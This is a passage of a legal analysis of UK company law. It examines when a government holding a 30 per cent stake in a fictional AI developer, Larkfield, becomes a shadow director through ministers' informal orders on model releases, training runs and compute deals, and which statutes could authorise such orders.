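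The nominees cannot invent a reason to conceal the minister's order. If Ellis told the board that she disliked the marketing plan, while secretly carrying out the order, she would struggle to show good faith after *Saxon Woods v Costa*. If the intelligence is classified, the nominees should tell the board that they have a conflict they cannot fully explain, and ask the department to brief a director with security clearance. If the department refuses, they may have to stay out of the vote, and the release would then go ahead by three votes to two.

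The minutes would record the vote and perhaps the arguments, but not the telephone call. A claimant would need call records, a note by the minister's private office or testimony from one of the nominees. The equivalent papers about the Post Office became public because of a public inquiry, which few companies ever face.

#### Repeated orders that the whole board obeys

Over the next two years the minister emails all seven directors nine times. He tells them to postpone two more releases, turn away a foreign customer and drop a plan to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model on one's own computers. The directors discuss each email and comply every time.

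The state is now probably a shadow director. Four directors would be a governing majority, and all seven comply. The orders concern what Larkfield sells and to whom, which is central to its business. Under *Deverell*, the directors' compliance counts despite their discussions. Neither 2015 exemption applies, because these are orders and the minister has no statutory power to give them.

A claimant could prove most of this from the emails and the minutes. It is less certain that the claimant could recover anything from the department, because the Companies Act and the wrongful trading provisions probably do not bind the Crown. The directors have no such protection, and all seven, including the five the state did not choose, could be liable if they stopped judging for themselves what was good for Larkfield.

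Dunn and Ellis should warn the minister early that his emails are putting the whole board in a difficult position. They should ask him either to offer advice the board is free to reject or to find a statutory power. They must also keep judging each request on its merits. An occasional refusal would help the state's defence but would not be enough by itself, as the *Instant Access* case showed.

#### An official who approves training runs

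A training run is the computation that produces a model. A large one can occupy thousands of chips for months, so the choice of runs largely determines what an AI company can sell. Suppose the state's investment agreement requires a government official to approve any run costing more than £5 million.

Under *Smithton v Naggar*, a person who approves somebody else's proposal does not generally become a director. If Larkfield's scientists design the runs, its board adopts the budget and the official only agrees or refuses, he is using a shareholder's right of veto. It would be different if he chose the data, set the size of each run and decided which project got the chips next.

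Even then the claim would be difficult, because at many AI companies the chief scientist makes those choices, and doing a manager's work does not make someone a de facto director. The claimant would have to show that Larkfield's board normally took these decisions itself and that the official had effectively joined it. Minutes showing that he attended a board committee as an equal would help, as would an organisation chart that put him above the chief scientist. If he was a de facto director, neither 2015 exemption would protect him.

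His orders could also contribute to a shadow directorship claim against the state. When he says "run it at half the size, without the chemistry data", he goes beyond a veto and tells the company what to do. If the directors regularly adopted such instructions as their own decisions, a claimant could cite the instructions as evidence alongside the minister's emails.

The nominees should not assume that a run is sensible just because the official approved it. He is checking it on the government's behalf, and it may still be a bad use of £5 million. The nominees should also tell the board if his refusals threaten the company's business.

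This arrangement would leave unusually good evidence. The official would sign each approval, and Larkfield's systems would record when each run began, how many chips it used and whether anyone changed the settings after he saw them.

#### Computing power on conditions

The government already gives selected start-ups free time on its supercomputers. Sovereign AI advertises up to a million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, or about six weeks on 1,000 chips. That is a lot for a start-up but little for a leading developer. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 31 million GPU hours. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, recipients go through due diligence and must comply with the law.

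Suppose the government offers Larkfield a million hours of computing time if the company lets government scientists test the resulting model for 30 days before release and keeps the weights in the UK. The board compares this with the price of renting chips elsewhere and signs. The government has offered a bargain, much as a lender does, so it has not directed the board. Because Larkfield itself made the agreement, its directors can keep to the 30-day delay without breaching their duty of independent judgment.

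Dunn should disclose her conflict when the board discusses the offer, because she works for the supplier. She would be wise to stay out of the vote. Ellis should disclose any obligations she owes the government, even though she is not a civil servant.

The contract is good evidence of what the government was entitled to ask for. Suppose Larkfield is halfway through a run when an official threatens to cut off the computers unless the company drops a customer the contract does not mention. Larkfield may have no time to move the work, and its directors may reasonably give in to save the run. The government could cite *Buzzle* and argue that the directors made a commercial choice. That argument is weaker in England than in Australia, especially if officials make such threats repeatedly. The threat might also be a breach of contract, which would be much easier to prove than shadow directorship.

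#### A statutory order

If an Act allows the minister to order Larkfield to delay a release, and he does so in the way the Act requires, the exemption for statutory functions applies, as it did to the directions to British Steel. It applies however many valid orders he gives, even if the board obeys them all.

Dunn and Ellis no longer have to decide whether a delay is good for Larkfield, because the company must obey the law. The board should still check that the order is valid and covers the model, and should limit the damage by warning customers and putting staff on other work. If the directors think the order is unlawful, they can take advice on challenging it in court. The nominees should stay out of that discussion if they helped to prepare the order.

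The order itself records who decided, when and under which power.

### Which Act could a minister use?

#### The National Security and Investment Act 2021

This Act is the most powerful existing tool. It lets the government examine acquisitions of companies and assets. AI is one of the sensitive sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of certain companies. The government can also examine smaller purchases that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy.

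A minister who finds a risk to national security can make any order they reasonably consider necessary and proportionate to deal with it. An order can block or reverse a purchase, bar the buyer from seeing sensitive technology, or appoint somebody to supervise part of the business. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86 per cent of a Welsh semiconductor factory it had already bought. Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government must publish a notice of each final order, though it can leave out sensitive details.

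The minister can act only when somebody is gaining control of a company or an asset. If a foreign fund wanted 26 per cent of Larkfield, the minister could allow the purchase on condition that the fund never had access to the weights. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, and it could block an exclusive licence for Larkfield's weights in the same way.

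An ordinary release is harder to bring within the Act. Customers who use a model on Larkfield's servers are buying a service and probably do not gain control of an asset. Publishing the weights is a closer case, since anyone who downloads them can use them. A minister might argue that each business that downloaded the weights had acquired an asset, but the Act's procedures suit identifiable buyers, and no reported case appears to have tested the argument. Nor could the minister sensibly rely on the state's purchase of 30 per cent, because he would have to show that it had created the risk.

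The minister who wanted to delay the March release therefore could not have used this Act, unless a separate deal was the source of the danger. He also could not have used it to protect jobs in Manchester, because the risk must be to national security.

#### Cyber security and emergency powers

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services and some digital businesses, including cloud providers, to protect their systems. A regulator can order them to correct failures. Developing AI models does not by itself bring a company within these rules, but selling cloud computing may, unless the company is very small.

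The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, introduced in November 2025, was drafted to extend the rules to large data centres and to let a minister direct regulated organisations on national security grounds. A minister could use such a power to order a data centre that hosts Larkfield's models to shut out an intruder. It is a poor basis for delaying a well-protected model over what customers might do with it, because the legislation is about attacks on the organisation's own systems, while the minister is worried that the model will help people attack other people's systems.

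In an extreme case the government could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It would need an emergency that threatened serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, and would have to show that existing powers might be too slow or ineffective. The regulations would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them, and after 30 days in any event, so the government would have to make them again to impose a three-month delay. If the danger fell short of such an emergency, Parliament could pass a special Act, as it did for steel in one day.

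### What the register of significant control would reveal

UK companies must identify the people who ultimately control them, and Companies House puts most of this information on a public register. A person must appear if they hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, or can appoint or remove a majority of the board. Anyone else must also appear if they have, or actually exercise, "significant influence or control". Companies with shares on certain stock exchanges are exempt because they make other disclosures.

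The register would show the state's 30 per cent of Larkfield as a holding of more than 25 per cent but not more than 50, and would name the state's holding company as the owner. A reader would have to look up that company to find the government behind it. If a department held the shares directly, the register would name the department, since the rules apply to governments as well as individuals.

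The register would not show whether the state was passive or had been running the board by email. The category for significant influence applies only to people who do not already qualify through their shares, votes or power over appointments. A government with 30 per cent would therefore have the same entry before and after it became a shadow director. A government with 10 per cent that sent the same nine emails should appear under significant influence, because that category includes shadow directors under the official guidance. In practice Larkfield would have to recognise the influence and report it, which might embarrass both sides.

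Most of Sovereign AI's stakes are probably too small for this register. The shareholder list that a private company files at Companies House is more useful because it has no minimum holding, although it may name a nominee shareholder. Companies House also lists Dunn and Ellis as directors but does not record who chose them. Larkfield's articles are public and might contain the state's right to appoint two directors, but that right could instead be in a separate shareholders' agreement, which can usually stay private.

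### Do the rules encourage private steering?

One view is that these rules protect people who cannot protect themselves. Private investors own 70 per cent of Larkfield and would bear the same share of any fall in its value if the state sacrificed the £12 million contract. Its suppliers have no vote. A minister who wants the public to benefit from a delay can ask Parliament for the power to order one, and can offer compensation, instead of passing the cost to the company's investors.

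Critics could answer that the rules make ministers avoid the clearest forms of communication, and the example partly supports this argument. Nine open emails to the whole board could make the state a shadow director, but nine telephone calls to Dunn and Ellis probably could not, unless at least two other directors habitually followed them. The state is safer if it works privately through its nominees, who carry the legal risk and may be reluctant to tell anyone.

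Past interventions give the critics less support. The 2019 warning about the Post Office did not stop ministers from putting pressure on the board. *Keating* is better evidence of informal steering, but nothing in the case suggests that the Irish government chose letters over a directive because it feared becoming a shadow director. At British Steel, ministers asked Parliament for a power they lacked.

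Ministers also have reasons for secrecy about an AI release that have nothing to do with company law. They may not want to reveal what the security services know, or to publicise a dangerous capability before anyone has fixed the flaws it exploits. Repealing the shadow director rules would leave the minister's February telephone call secret and remove one of the few ways Larkfield's creditors might later find out about such calls and claim for their losses.

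The critics' argument is stronger where it concerns the gap in ministers' powers. The minister who telephoned Dunn and Ellis may have had an excellent reason to delay the model, but no existing Act clearly let him order a delay, and he could not be sure that the board would take his advice. If ministers could delay dangerous releases by a written order that was eventually published, they would have less reason to use their nominees. A minister who wanted to avoid publication altogether could still use them, so the nominees' duty to the company would still matter.
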